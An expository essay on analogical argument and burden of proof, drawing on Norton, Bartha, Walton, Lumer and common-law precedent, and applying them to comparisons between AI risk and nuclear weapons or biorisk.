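Norton argues that Galileo's inference depends on the dark patterns on the moon being shadows cast by straight rays of light, and hardly at all on the moon's similarity to the Earth. A person's head turning towards a lantern would have served Galileo equally well as a comparison, because light reaches the tip of the nose first. Nobody could refute him by pointing out that the moon is smaller than the Earth or has no trees, but a difference in how light travels near the moon would have been a serious objection.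 Galileo suspected that a dense substance surrounded the moon and affected what people saw of it, so he had to assume that it didn't bend light enough to produce the bright points as a kind of mirage.

Norton's example from engineering shows that we sometimes need measurements to discover which differences matter. A hot gas flowing through a tube loses momentum through friction with the walls and also loses heat to them. The Reynolds analogy treats the two processes as the same. It gives the equation f/8 = St, where f measures friction and St measures heat transfer. Engineers like it because friction is much easier to measure than heat transfer. But experiments showed that it holds only roughly for gases in turbulent flow, and fails for liquids in turbulent flow and for any fluid in smooth flow. The difference between a gas and a liquid is therefore enough to invalidate the inference from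 friction to heat transfer.

Bartha accepts that there is no universal rule, but thinks Norton's account excludes too much. The account works when investigators already have evidence for a fact that covers both cases, as Galileo did for light and shadow. Often they have no such fact and use the analogy to find one. People can see that the result about rectangles might extend to boxes long before they know the general theorem covering both. Similarly, some nineteenth-century physicists thought that atoms might produce light as tuning forks produce sound, so they looked for whole-number ratios among the frequencies in hydrogen's spectrum. They had no separate evidence that atoms behave like tuning forks, so on Norton's account the idea had no justification. It eventually failed, but Bartha thinks it was reasonable to test.

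Bartha and Norton disagree less than they seem to, because they set standards for conclusions of different strength. A diplomat deciding whether to propose talks on AI can rely on a comparison that meets Bartha's standard, but a government that plans to rely on the success of those talks for its security needs something closer to what Norton asks for, such as evidence that rivals who share a danger generally reach agreement, and that this holds for dangers like AI.

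### Three ways a difference can matter

A simple model shows how a difference can affect a conclusion that rests on a cause. Let C be 1 if the cause is present and 0 if it is absent. When present, it pushes towards the outcome with strength s, while opposing causes push the other way with total strength K. The outcome occurs if

sC − K > 0.

The formula has only three terms, so a difference between precedent and target can matter in only three ways:

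- It can remove the cause, changing C from 1 to 0. This is the kind of difference that Bartha calls a critical disanalogy.
- It can add a counteracting cause, which raises K. Cold has this effect on the prospects for life on Mars.
- It can change the size of the effect by changing s.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that s = 10 and K = 4 in the precedent. The total is 6, and the outcome occurs. If the target lacks the cause, the total is −4 and the outcome does not occur. A new counteracting cause of strength 3 lowers the total from 6 to 3, so the outcome still occurs, but one of strength 8 lowers it to −2 and prevents the outcome. Halving s leaves a total of 1, and the outcome still occurs. A difference can therefore have a real effect without changing a yes-or-no conclusion. If the conclusion is about how large the effect will be, even a modest change in s can make it false.

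Each of these changes can go in the other direction. The warmth of ancient Mars lowers K, so it helps the argument for life. The model is crude, because real causes can interact instead of adding up, and nobody can quantify most of the causes in an argument about AI. But it is good enough for sorting differences, because a critic who uses it has to name the term that a difference is supposed to change.

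### One precedent, three conclusions

People draw several conclusions from the comparison with nuclear weapons, and each depends on its own link. The grid below sets three of these conclusions against four differences between AI and nuclear weapons. The last is that people have seen what atomic bombs do to cities, but nobody has seen an AI takeover.

| Conclusion and link | AI has many uses | AI systems may act on their own | Rivals can hardly inspect each other's AI work | Nobody has seen an AI takeover |
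|---|---|---|---|---|
| The United States and China can agree on measures against takeover, because both would lose from one | Adds a weak counteracting cause: some measures may cost a country useful products | Does no harm, and may add a motive to agree | Adds a counteracting cause: each side must allow for cheating | May remove the cause: a government that doubts the danger has no motive to agree |
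| An AI disaster could be as bad as a nuclear war, because both technologies can do harm on a vast scale | Increases the effect: harm can reach more parts of society | Increases the effect: harm can continue after people try to stop it | No effect | No effect on the harm, though estimates of it are less certain |
| AI will spread to more countries, as nuclear weapons did, because governments want powerful technologies | Strengthens the cause: governments have more reasons to want it | May add a counteracting cause: some governments may be afraid to build it | Weakens a counteracting cause: governments can build it in secret | Weakens a counteracting cause: fewer governments hold back out of fear |

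The inspection column shows most clearly why the conclusion has to come first. The difficulty of inspection makes an agreement less likely, but it doesn't affect how bad a disaster would be, since a takeover does the same damage whether or not inspectors had found the project that caused it. (It might make a disaster more likely, but that is a separate conclusion and would need its own row.) The same difference supports the comparison when the conclusion is about the spread of AI, because a country that can hide its work is harder to stop.

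The most damaging entry is in the top right corner. The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki left little room for doubt about atomic bombs, but leaders in Washington or Beijing may regard AI takeover as science fiction. That would break the link in Hinton's argument. The objection depends on what those leaders believe, which people can investigate and which may change. The other entries are also hypotheses that a critic or defender of the comparison would need to check.

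### The dispute over biorisk

A comparison between AI and biological dangers led to an argument about whether anyone can judge an analogy without knowing its purpose. David Manheim, who studies catastrophic risks, wrote a blog post called *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*. "Biorisk" covers natural pandemics, laboratory accidents and biological weapons. Manheim thought comparisons were often useful, but he found the differences in this case "much more compelling than the analogies."

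He grouped them under three headings. First, pathogens attack bodies, which change little and which medicine increasingly understands, while AI could do harm through computer systems, infrastructure, the economy and politics. Second, countries have health systems and a treaty against biological weapons, but he estimated that only a few thousand people were working to manage the risks of AI. Third, when he wrote, standards for reporting diseases were mandatory, but no organization existed to receive reports of AI incidents.

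Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in the comments that a difference can only invalidate a particular point someone is making. He objected to adding up the similarities and subtracting the differences to get what he mockingly called a "General Factor of Analogizability". He asked whether the similarities between himself and Manheim were more compelling than the differences. The two men are nearly identical if the topic is anatomy but probably not if it is films, so the question has no answer until someone names the topic.

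He also worried about how people would use the post. Someone might argue that the world could neglect its defences even after an early AI disaster, as it did after COVID-19. An opponent could then dismiss the argument by citing Manheim's title, although none of the differences Manheim describes affects it.

Manheim replied that ideal reasoners would keep the similarities and differences apart, but that real people were not doing so. The post says that comparisons between the two risks have "directly inspired policies", but it doesn't name any. It also warns that the differences alone are not enough to reject similar approaches to AI and biorisk. When a commenter pointed out that nobody can communicate without analogies, Manheim agreed and gave examples he would accept. One was that AI progress is exponential, and COVID-19 showed the need to intervene early in such cases. He strongly opposed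 general claims, such as that AI needs to be regulated the way pathogens are.

Byrnes is right about the logic, and Manheim's examples support him. The comparison with COVID-19 is explicitly based on exponential growth, and Manheim accepts it despite all the differences he has listed. His reply to Byrnes is a claim about how people behave. He supports it only with his own experience of such discussions, but it is plausible. A person who says that governments should regulate AI like pathogens is recommending many policies at once, and each policy needs its own link between AI and pathogens.

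Some of those links fail. Manheim notes that laboratory researchers generally accept safety protocols because they protect the researchers themselves. An AI developer who skips a safety test usually runs no such personal risk, so the success of protocols in biology is a poor reason to expect AI developers to follow theirs willingly. Other differences on his list do not weaken the policy they seem to count against. For instance, no body exists to receive reports of AI incidents, but this is no objection to creating one on the model of disease reporting, because anyone who proposes it already assumes that there isn't one.

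## Who has to show that a difference matters

Two people can agree on what a comparison depends on and still disagree about who has to show whether a difference matters. Suppose someone defends Hinton's argument that the United States and China can reach an agreement, and a critic answers that AI is harder to inspect than nuclear weapons. If neither can show whether this would prevent an agreement, whoever has the burden of proof loses the point.

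In *Burden of Proof*, the philosopher Douglas Walton (1988) defines the burden as the strength of argument one side needs to reasonably persuade the other. In one of his examples, an old exchange about hunting, a critic calls a sportsman barbaric for killing hares and trout, and the sportsman asks why the critic eats the flesh of harmless cattle. If the critic starts to justify his diet, he takes on a burden that belongs to the sportsman. Walton thinks the critic should instead reply that the sportsman has not shown the two cases to be parallel. Richard Whately, a nineteenth-century writer on rhetoric, compared people who forget to insist on their opponent's burden to an army that leaves a fort it could have held and loses in the open field.

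In the hunting example, the person who draws the comparison has the burden of proof. Walton's later theory puts more of that burden on critics, because a comparison of the right form creates a presumption in favour of its conclusion, and anyone who objects has to respond.

### Walton's scheme and its critical questions

The theory describes common patterns of reasoning, called argumentation schemes, that support a conclusion without guaranteeing it. For example, one scheme goes from an expert's statement to the truth of what the expert said. Walton (2014), in *Argumentation Schemes for Argument from Analogy*, gives this scheme for two cases, C1 and C2:

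1. Generally, C1 is similar to C2.
2. A is true in C1.
3. Therefore A is true in C2.

Every scheme comes with critical questions, which a listener can use to look for weak points. The scheme for analogy has three:

- Do C1 and C2 differ in ways that would tend to undermine the similarity?
- Is A the right conclusion to draw about C1?
- Is there another case, C3, that also resembles C1 but calls for a different conclusion?

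The first question is only about differences that undermine the similarity, so pointing out a difference is not enough to answer it. But the question doesn't specify whether the critic has to show that a difference undermines the similarity or the person making the comparison has to show that it doesn't.

Walton applies the scheme to Judith Thomson's 1971 argument about abortion. Thomson imagines a person who wakes up in hospital connected to a famous violinist. Music lovers have kidnapped the person because the violinist needs the person's kidneys for nine months and will die if unplugged. Most people think the person may unplug him anyway. Thomson concludes that a pregnant woman may likewise end her pregnancy.

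Walton mentions two differences between the violinist story and pregnancy. The first is that the person in the story did nothing to become connected to the violinist, so Walton thinks the argument applies only to pregnancies the woman had no choice about, such as those resulting from rape. This difference is clearly relevant, because the kidnapping is a large part of why the person seems free to leave. The second is that the violinist is a stranger, while a woman and a fetus are arguably related. Here someone still has to explain why being related would create a duty to stay connected, and Thomson's supporters and opponents can each say that the other side has to give the explanation.

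### What asking a question does

Early writers on critical questions mostly thought that someone could ask one without taking on a burden of proof. According to *Advances in the Theory of Argumentation Schemes and Critical Questions* (Godden and Walton, 2007), they held that an appropriate question returns the burden to the arguer and defeats the argument until the arguer gives a satisfactory answer.

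The philosopher Robert Pinto objected that arguers can often answer a critical question in a few words, without new evidence. Suppose someone argues that a goal requires one of three actions, and a critic asks whether there is another way to reach it. The arguer can reply that those are all the options they can think of, and ask whether the critic knows of another. If the critic doesn't, the argument is as good as it was before. Pinto concluded that the critic bears the burden of finding contrary evidence, and that critical questions are only "signposts" to where it might be.

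Godden and Walton accept part of each view. They distinguish a weak way of asking, which only probes the argument, from a strong way, which implies an objection. A critic who asks "Could inspectors find a secret AI project?" in order to learn the answer asserts nothing, so has nothing to prove. If the critic means that inspectors obviously couldn't, the question contains an assertion, and the critic has to support it. The weak question can still be useful, since the arguer may realize they never considered inspection.

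A weak question gives the critic only a temporary advantage. Godden and Walton say that once the arguer has answered, the critic has to show that the answer is inadequate. No list of questions covers everything that could be wrong with an argument, so a critic could otherwise get an answer about inspection, move on to the speed of AI progress and then to the number of AI companies, and never concede anything. Godden and Walton propose settling each question separately. The exchange about inspection ends when one side cannot meet its burden on that question, and the conclusion stands provisionally until someone brings new information.

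### Assumptions and exceptions

Another possibility is that the burden depends on what the question is about. Someone who relies on an expert assumes that the expert has looked at the evidence, and a listener can reasonably ask whether that is true without giving a reason. But a listener who asks whether the expert is lying is making an accusation and should have some grounds for it.

Gordon, Prakken and Walton, in *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof*, build this distinction into a mathematical model of argument. The model has three kinds of premise:

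- The arguer has to support an ordinary premise.
- An assumption holds until someone questions it, and then the arguer has to support it.
- An exception defeats the argument if it is true, but the critic has to prove it.

The model also records whether people have stated, questioned, accepted or rejected each statement. It assigns the burden for each premise separately, so someone who has to prove a conclusion doesn't have to prove everything it depends on. Gordon and Walton designed an earlier version, described in *The Carneades Argumentation Framework*, to represent critical questions. That version called assumptions "presumptions".

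An invented conversation shows how much the classification can matter. Ruth argues that the United States and China can agree on measures against AI takeover, because both would lose from a takeover. Omar asks whether the two governments could inspect each other's AI work well enough. Neither of them knows, and the conversation ends there.

If Ruth's argument assumes that inspection would be good enough, she has lost, at least for now, because Omar questioned the assumption and she couldn't support it. But if poor inspection is an exception to her argument, Omar had to prove that inspection would be too poor. He didn't, so Ruth has won. They said the same things and knew the same facts in both versions. The table adds two other ways the conversation could have continued.

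| After Omar's question | Good inspection is an assumption | Poor inspection is an exception |
|---|---|---|
| Neither has evidence | Omar wins | Ruth wins |
| Ruth shows that inspection would be good enough | Ruth wins | Ruth wins |
| Omar shows that inspection would be too poor for an agreement | Omar wins | Omar wins |

The classification changes the winner only in the first row, where nobody has evidence. Many arguments about advanced AI are in this position.

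We can't tell from a premise's wording whether it is an assumption or an exception. Omar could turn any exception into an assumption by saying that Ruth assumes there is no obstacle to an agreement. Ruth could do the opposite by treating the existence of a shared danger as something her critics have to disprove. We can use the model to work out what follows once a premise is classified, but we still need a reason to classify it one way or the other.

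### Lumer's objection

The philosopher Christoph Lumer would say that we learn little about China and the United States from a conversation whose winner depends on such a choice. In *An Epistemological Appraisal of Walton's Argument Schemes* (2022), he suspects that shifting the burden of proof may be "like a move in a game of chess", which follows the rules but has no connection with truth or knowledge.

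Lumer points out that people can evaluate an argument without any dialogue. A reader can check the reasoning of an author who died centuries ago, with nobody present to bear a burden. An argument's quality doesn't depend on whether the listener is gullible or rejects everything. If a critic finds a mistake, it was there before the critic asked about it. He accepts that critical questions are useful hints about where to look for mistakes, but denies that asking or answering them determines how good an argument is.

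Lumer also examined the 104 schemes in the standard collection by Walton, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno. He judged 79 of them invalid because they don't guarantee that the conclusion is acceptable, and he thinks nearly all the schemes for analogy can't easily be repaired. The number reflects a demanding standard, since a scheme fails if it leaves out a premise the conclusion needs. But his criticism does apply to the scheme for analogy, which goes from a general similarity to a specific conclusion without stating any link between them.

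Lumer's remedy is to turn the critical questions into premises. For example, in one of Walton's schemes, a listener concludes that a claim is true because someone in a position to know has asserted it, and one critical question is whether that person is honest. Lumer makes the source's honesty a premise. He also adds the premises that such sources are right about 95 percent of the time, an illustrative figure, and that the listener has no better information. The listener then concludes that the claim has a probability of 0.95. If a second expert contradicts the first, the last premise is no longer true and the listener has to recalculate the probability.

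Lumer's remedy shows that Ruth needs a figure like 95 percent for rival governments that share a danger, but nobody has one, so the remedy can't fix her argument. If Ruth and Omar both want to know whether an agreement is possible, they should also admit that they don't know how good inspection would be, and neither should become more confident because the other has no more answers.

Lumer is right that the burden of proof can't settle what is true, but people still need it to divide up the work and decide what to presume until that work is finished. Macagno and Walton describe legal presumptions as practical devices for when there isn't enough evidence to prove a claim but the reasoning has to move forward. Lumer's premise about better information also leaves open who should look for that information. A good rule would lead people to discover the differences that matter without making them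 spend time on the rest.

### Three ways to assign the burden

One rule puts the whole burden on the critic, so that once an arguer points out a similarity, the conclusion stands until someone shows that a difference defeats it. This rule makes comparisons too easy to make, because anyone can find a similarity between any two things. An arguer could say that AI resembles electricity because firms sell both to households, and that rival powers need no treaty to limit AI because they needed none to limit electricity. Someone else could say that AI resembles nuclear weapons, which did require treaties. These conclusions contradict each other, yet both would stand until somebody refuted them. A critic would also have to do serious work to answer each comparison, while an arguer could produce another in a few seconds.

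The opposite rule requires the arguer to show that no difference between the cases matters. This makes objections too easy to raise. In the earlier calculation with twenty cases, any two of them differed on 524,288 predicates. An arguer who spent one minute on each would need 364 days without sleep, while the critic could name the next one in a moment. No comparison could meet this standard, including those that critics of AI risk arguments rely on, such as the comparison with electricity.

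Hume's claim that every difference between two cases weakens the evidence seems to support the second rule. In his *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, the character Philo uses it against the argument that the universe must have a designer because a house has one. If every difference weakens a comparison, the critic only has to name one, and the person making the comparison has to make up for the lost support. Walton reports that a widely used logic textbook by Irving Copi and Carl Cohen also lists the number of differences as a criterion for judging an analogy.

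Taken literally, the claim is false, because some differences strengthen a conclusion. For example, the warmth of ancient Mars strengthens the argument that it had life. A more careful version is true when we know little about what produces an outcome. Suppose a comparison has 50 unexamined differences, each with an independent 1 percent chance of breaking the link. The link then has a 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent, chance of surviving them all. With only 10 such differences, the chance would be about 90 percent. Hume was therefore right to trust comparisons between close cases more than those between remote ones.

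But a critic doesn't lower the 61 percent by naming one of the 50 differences. The calculation already includes it, because the arguer knew that the cases differed in many unexamined ways. The estimate should change when someone examines the difference. The chance that the link survives rises very slightly, to 0.99⁴⁹, if the difference turns out to be harmless, and falls to zero if it breaks the link. Hume's claim is a reason to draw modest conclusions from remote precedents, but the critic still has to say why a difference matters.

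The third rule divides the burden between the arguer, who has to state the link and support it, and the critic, who has to give a reason why a difference breaks it. Formal theories of argument allow this division. For example, in *Formalising arguments about the burden of persuasion*, Prakken and Sartor extend a logic in which both sides of a dispute can have burdens.

Dividing the burden also lets Ruth and Omar classify their premises. Ruth's link is that governments that would lose from a disaster have a reason to prevent it. This motivates them only if they believe in the danger, so Omar can ask, without any evidence of his own, whether leaders in Washington and Beijing believe that AI could take over. Ruth then has to support her claim that they do or will. Good inspection isn't part of the link. Poor inspection would be a counteracting cause, so if Omar thinks it would prevent an agreement,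 he has to explain why, perhaps because each country would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

Ruth has to show more if she claims more. To say that an agreement is possible, she needs a motive for it and no known obstacle that rules it out. To say that an agreement is *likely*, she has to claim that the motive is stronger than the obstacles, so she has to estimate the strength of the obstacles she knows about, including inspection. Omar also has to show more if he goes from saying that poor inspection makes an agreement harder to saying that it makes one impossible.

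It is a bad strategy for an arguer to state a very simple link, such as "rivals who share a danger always agree," and leave the rest to the critic. One case in which rivals shared a danger and failed to agree would refute that link.

### Arguers who cannot state the link

A more serious objection is that people often can't say what their link is. *The Distinctiveness Problem of Analogical Arguments* (Liao 2024) describes a debate about whether they should have to. Bruce Waller thinks that an analogy only helps us notice a principle we already accept, and that the principle alone supports the conclusion. In Thomson's case, the principle might be that we have no duty to keep someone alive if we did nothing to take on that duty. Trudy Govier replies that people usually reason directly from one case to another. They sense an important resemblance but can't state it clearly, and she thinks it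 is unfair to attribute to them a principle they never had in mind.

Liao replies on Waller's behalf that people can be committed to a principle before they put it into words, although he then argues that the similarities are still essential to the argument. For the burden of proof, it is enough that stating the principle helps both sides. Once Thomson's supporters have stated it, an opponent who points out that the woman and the fetus are related can see the need to explain why being related would create a duty that nobody took on.

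Govier is right that demanding an exact principle would exclude good arguments. Franklin couldn't have supplied one, because he didn't know why pointed metal attracted the electrical fluid. The arguer should therefore have to supply a link, but only one as exact as the conclusion requires. An arguer who can say only that two cases seem alike in some important way may have found something worth investigating, but the critic doesn't have to disprove the similarity.

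Access to evidence can also justify an adjustment. In another of Walton's examples, a customer sues a dry cleaner for losing her dress. She has lost the receipt, and the cleaner has no record of the dress. The judge rules for the cleaner because the customer had to prove that she left it there. This seems fair partly because customers can keep their receipts. By contrast, suppose an AI company compares its model to an aircraft that has passed its safety tests, and a critic suspects that the model's tests were less thorough. Normally the critic would have to support this suspicion, but only the company has the test results. Requiring the critic to produce them would reward secrecy, so the company should have to show what its tests covered.

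### When the stakes are high

People who worry about AI sometimes argue that because the danger is so large, the burden of proof falls on those who deny it. This kind of argument is persuasive in ordinary life. Walton describes a man called Larry who picks up a gun without knowing whether it is loaded. Larry should treat it as loaded, even without evidence that it is, because he has to do something with it and a mistake could kill someone.

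Some writers put the burden on the other side for a different reason. *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence*, a post on an online forum, argues that AI risk is the ordinary claim and that "safe" AI is the extreme one. One reply says that a commercially successful AI system has to respond reasonably well to its users' wishes, so today's systems are already aligned (made to do what people want) well enough. The reply compares AI to other products, which ordinarily work as their makers intend, while the post compares building AI to creating a more powerful rival species, which would ordinarily be dangerous. Neither writer can show that their comparison is better by calling their claim ordinary, because what counts as ordinary depends on the comparison they have already chosen.

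The argument from stakes avoids this problem, but it establishes less than people may think. Let p be the probability of a disaster, L the loss it would cause, and c the cost of a precaution that would prevent it. On average, the precaution is worth its cost if

pL > c, or equivalently p > c/L.

Suppose a disaster would cause a loss of 1,000, and a precaution that prevents it costs 5. The precaution is worth taking if the probability of disaster is above 0.5 percent. If a comparison suggests that the probability is 10 percent, and a critic finds a relevant difference that reduces it to 5 percent, the precaution is still worth taking. But if the precaution costs 80, the probability has to be above 8 percent, so the critic's difference means the precaution is no longer worth taking.

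In both examples the critic's evidence halves the probability. The stakes affect how high the probability must be before someone should act, but they don't affect the probability itself. Larry should point the gun away from people, but his fear of an accident is no reason to take a small bet at even odds that the gun is loaded. If large stakes did count as evidence, a person could win an argument by describing a worse disaster. If one person said that AI might kill everyone, and another said that without advanced AI humanity will have no defence against an engineered plague, each would have to disprove the other's story.

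Belief and action are harder to separate when someone has to declare a question settled. An official who certifies a drug as safe is acting as well as stating a belief, and should ask for more evidence than someone who is merely curious about the drug. High stakes can therefore justify keeping a question open longer. Someone who wants governments to give up on an AI agreement because inspection is difficult needs a stronger case than someone who only wants them to plan for cheating. But an unsettled question is not evidence of danger, and a drug that hasn't been certified may still be safe.

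The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio mostly discusses how people should act. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he is concerned about experiments with a "non-trivial risk" of creating artificial general intelligence (AGI) that nobody controls. Such a risk can be a good reason not to run an experiment, even if a disaster is unlikely. Bengio also thinks that humanity could benefit immensely if it solves the problems of control and coordination. On his view, then, a precaution that delayed these benefits would have a drawback, which people would have to weigh against the risk.

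Companies also have an interest in who bears the burden of proof. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* notes that industries accused of causing harm usually ask for more evidence. In a lawsuit over addictive design, for instance, experts from Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame the companies' products. AI executives, by contrast, say that their own products could wipe out civilization, and AlgorithmWatch thinks they rely more on images from *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* than on facts. If so, they have not met the burden of proof for that claim, however large the danger they describe. Their motives are a good reason to check their claims, but don't determine whether a particular comparison holds.

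## How courts decide whether a factual difference counts

Often one lawyer cites an earlier decision, the other points to a difference in the facts, and the judge has to decide whether that difference matters and give reasons. Courts in England, the United States and other common law countries, where judges make part of the law by deciding cases, have done this for centuries. Ruth and Omar had nobody to rule on whether poor inspection would prevent an agreement on AI, but they can borrow some of the questions a judge would ask.

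### Precedent and ratio

A legal precedent is a court's decision on a disputed point of law that later courts have to respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* uses an example in which a trustee (someone who manages property for another person's benefit) wrongfully gives the property away. The person who should have benefited sues the recipient to get it back. The recipient paid nothing, but she acted in good faith, and the trustee had the legal power to transfer the property. Suppose the court orders her to return it.

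The court might rule that a person has to return property if (A) it belonged to a trust, (B) the trustee transferred it in breach of trust, and (C) the person did not pay for it. Lawyers call this ruling the *ratio decidendi*, or ratio. Other remarks in the judgment are *obiter dicta*, which don't bind later courts.

The ratio leaves out nearly everything about the case, including the recipient's age and what the property was, so a later recipient can't keep a gift merely because she is older than the first recipient. But a court doesn't have to apply the ratio to every case that fits it. It can distinguish the precedent by pointing to a difference that justifies another result. Suppose a second recipient also paid nothing, but has used the property as security for a loan because she thought it was hers. The court may let her keep it, since returning it would leave her worse off than if she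 had never received it.

Distinguishing a decision is milder than overruling it, because overruling declares the decision wrong and ends its force. Any court can distinguish a decision, even one it has no power to overrule. For example, the English Court of Appeal could not overrule the House of Lords, the country's highest court until 2009, but it could distinguish the Lords' decisions.

Lawyers also call it distinguishing when a fact in the ratio is missing, for instance because the second recipient paid the full price. In the earlier causal model, a missing fact removes the cause, while an added fact, such as the loan, is a counteracting cause.

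### Material facts and levels of description

The ratio, the part of a decision that binds later courts, can be hard to find because judges write long opinions and rarely label it. Even when they do, later courts don't have to accept their exact wording. In 1930 the legal scholar Arthur Goodhart proposed finding the ratio by identifying the facts the judge treated as material and the decision the judge based on them. He presumed that details of person, time, place, kind and amount were immaterial unless the judge indicated otherwise, so a difference in one of these details would not by itself count against applying the precedent.

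The Australian jurist Julius Stone objected that anyone can describe the same fact at many levels of generality. In *Donoghue v. Stevenson*, the case of the snail in the ginger beer, a court could describe the product as a beverage, something to consume, an article for human use, or a thing that can injure people if its maker is careless. It could describe the defendant as a maker of ginger beer, a manufacturer, or someone who worked on a thing that others would use, and the harm as a stomach illness, an illness, or an injury. These descriptions combine into 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 possible rulings. All of them fit the facts and the result, but only some would cover a later case about a badly made chair.

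The trust case has the same problem. The recipient paid nothing, which is also less than a reasonable price, less than the beneficiary would have accepted, and less than the best price on the open market. A later recipient who pays a token sum can keep the property if the material fact was paying nothing, but not if it was paying less than one of these amounts.

Judges usually decide how general a ruling is by looking at the reasons for it. If the ginger beer company was liable because customers couldn't see into the bottle, the duty should extend to other products whose defects customers can't see, whether or not they are drinks. According to the encyclopedia, however, the reasons sometimes leave this unclear, and then nobody can state the ruling very precisely.

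People who argue about AI also have to choose how broadly to describe a precedent. Nuclear weapons can be described as bombs, as weapons, or as technologies that could cause a disaster in which every country loses. A critic who says that AI is not a weapon has found a difference under the first two descriptions but not the third. Hinton's argument for an agreement relies on the third, because his reason is the shared loss. If he had argued that inspectors should count AI systems as they count warheads, he would have needed a narrower description, and the critic's objection would have been relevant.

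### The limits on distinguishing

Even with a complete list of the material facts, a court could still distinguish a precedent. The case of the recipient who took out a loan, for example, has all three facts in the ratio plus another. But if any extra fact were enough to distinguish a precedent, no precedent would bind anyone, because every new case has one.

The philosopher Joseph Raz stated two limits in 1979. A court that distinguishes a precedent has to make a new ruling that keeps every factor in the old ratio and adds at least one more. The new ruling must also still support the result of the old case. In symbols, let X mean that the recipient has to return the property, and let E mean that she took out a loan because she relied on the gift. The old ruling is

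A ∧ B ∧ C → X,

and the new one is

A ∧ B ∧ C ∧ E → ¬X.

The first recipient took out no loan, so the new ruling doesn't apply to her and she still has to return the property. Now let G mean that the recipient acted in good faith, and suppose a judge wants to rule that

A ∧ B ∧ C ∧ G → ¬X.

The new ruling keeps the old factors and adds one, but it breaks the second limit. The first recipient also acted in good faith, so she would have kept the property under this ruling.

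Grant Lamond, another legal philosopher, argued in 2005 that a court can't do this because a precedent is a decision about the balance of reasons in one case, which later courts must treat as correct. The first court knew that the recipient had acted in good faith and still decided against her. A judge who relies on good faith in a later case implies that the first court weighed the reasons wrongly, and only a court with the power to overrule the precedent may act on that view.

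Lamond's point rules out some common replies to Hinton. The United States and the Soviet Union reached agreements on nuclear weapons despite distrusting each other, so distrust alone doesn't show that the United States and China will never agree on AI. The reply that AI offers a military advantage fails for the same reason, because nuclear weapons offered one too. A critic could still argue that distrust is deeper now, or that it does more harm when inspection is difficult. Either would be a real difference between the two cases, but the critic would have to support the claim.

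The two formal limits still allow some very weak distinctions. Suppose the first trust case was about a painting and the second is about a house. A judge who dislikes the precedent could rule that recipients have to return trust property they didn't pay for unless it is a house. This ruling keeps the old factors, adds one, and doesn't change the result of the first case. On Lamond's account, the judge also has to ask whether the property being a house makes the recipient's case stronger than it was in the precedent. If it doesn't, the judge has to follow the precedent.

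Others have proposed stricter rules. Raz suggested that a court should make only the changes the earlier court would have made if it had faced the new facts. Frederick Schauer suggested a presumption against distinguishing. According to the encyclopedia, courts don't consistently follow either rule. Larry Alexander doubts that judges can generally make the comparison Lamond asks for. If he is right, formal rules can exclude some bad distinctions, but judges can't reliably recognize good ones.

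### From ginger beer to underwear and lifts

The cases that followed *Donoghue* show how judges have made these comparisons. A friend had bought the ginger beer for May Donoghue, so she had no contract with anyone who sold or made it. The House of Lords ruled on the facts as she alleged them, without deciding whether there had been a snail in the bottle. Lord Atkin said that a manufacturer owes consumers a duty of care if it intends its products to reach them as they left the factory, with no reasonable possibility that anyone will examine them on the way.

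In *Farr v. Butters*, a workman assembled a crane from parts. He noticed that some cogwheels fitted badly and marked them with chalk, but he started using the crane before anyone had repaired it. Unlike the consumers Lord Atkin described, he had a chance to inspect the product, so the Court of Appeal decided that the manufacturer was not liable.

*Grant v. Australian Knitting Mills* reached the Privy Council, the court in London that then heard appeals from Australia, in 1935. Richard Grant, a doctor in Adelaide, had developed a severe skin disease from woollen underwear in which the manufacturer had left too much of a sulphur compound. The manufacturer's lawyers tried to distinguish *Donoghue*. They pointed out that Mrs Donoghue had swallowed the harmful substance, whereas Dr Grant had worn it, and that the ginger beer came in a sealed bottle, while a shopkeeper could open the packets of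 underwear. They also argued that Dr Grant could have washed the underwear before he put it on.

The Privy Council rejected all of these. It saw no logical distinction between a harmful thing people swallow and one they put on their skin, and Lord Atkin had himself mentioned soap and ointment. The other two differences were stronger because they concerned the chance to discover or remove the defect, which was part of the reason for the duty, but they failed on the facts. Nobody could have found the chemical by any reasonable examination, with or without a seal, and the manufacturer did not expect customers to wash new underwear first.

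The lawyers also warned that if the court extended *Donoghue* at all, it would be unable to limit the extension. They imagined a foundry that makes a defective ship's rudder, which breaks years later and causes a wreck that kills many people. Lord Wright replied that such a case would involve many considerations far removed from the simple facts about the underwear. He could decide whether the knitting mill was liable without deciding the foundry's case.

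In *Haseldine v. Daw* (1941), a lift in a block of flats fell with a visitor inside because engineers had repaired it carelessly. The engineers had not manufactured the lift, and the building's owner could have had their work checked. The Court of Appeal still applied *Donoghue*, because a repairer can leave a hidden defect just as a manufacturer can, and the engineers had no reason to expect that anyone would check their work before people used the lift.

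A lift resembles a crane much more than it resembles a bottle of ginger beer, but for the purpose of this duty it is treated like the ginger beer. Someone who relied on overall similarity would treat the lift like the crane and reach the wrong result in *Haseldine*.

### Horty's reason model

In 2011 the philosopher John Horty modelled this kind of constraint mathematically. In his model, a case is a set of factors, each favouring one side. Suppose a case has two factors for the plaintiff (the person who sues), p1 and p2, and one for the defendant, d1. The court decides for the plaintiff and gives p1 as its reason.

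The court has then ranked two reasons. It decided that p1 outweighs d1 without any help from p2, which we can write as

{d1} < {p1}.

Later courts can add to this ranking but can't contradict it. Suppose a new case has p1 and d1 but not p2. Deciding for the defendant because of d1 would rank d1 above p1, so the judge has to decide for the plaintiff. The absence of p2 is a difference that weakens the plaintiff's case, but it doesn't change the outcome because the first court's reason didn't depend on p2.

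Suppose instead that the new case has a second factor for the defendant, d2. No court has ranked p1 against d2. The judge may still decide for the plaintiff, or may distinguish the precedent and decide for the defendant because of d2. The second choice adds

{p1} < {d2},

which is consistent with the first ranking, because d2 can outweigh p1 while p1 outweighs d1. From then on, the defendant has to win any case whose only factors are p1 and d2.

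Under a rival account, the result model, a precedent's force depends on who won, not on the court's reason. The precedent controls a new case only if the new case is at least as strong for the side that won. The new case must have every factor that favoured that side in the precedent, and no new factor favouring the other side.

| Factors in the new case | Reason model | Result model |
|---|---|---|
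| p1, p2, d1 | Plaintiff has to win | Plaintiff has to win |
| p1, d1 | Plaintiff has to win | Either side may win |
| p2, d1 | Either side may win | Either side may win |
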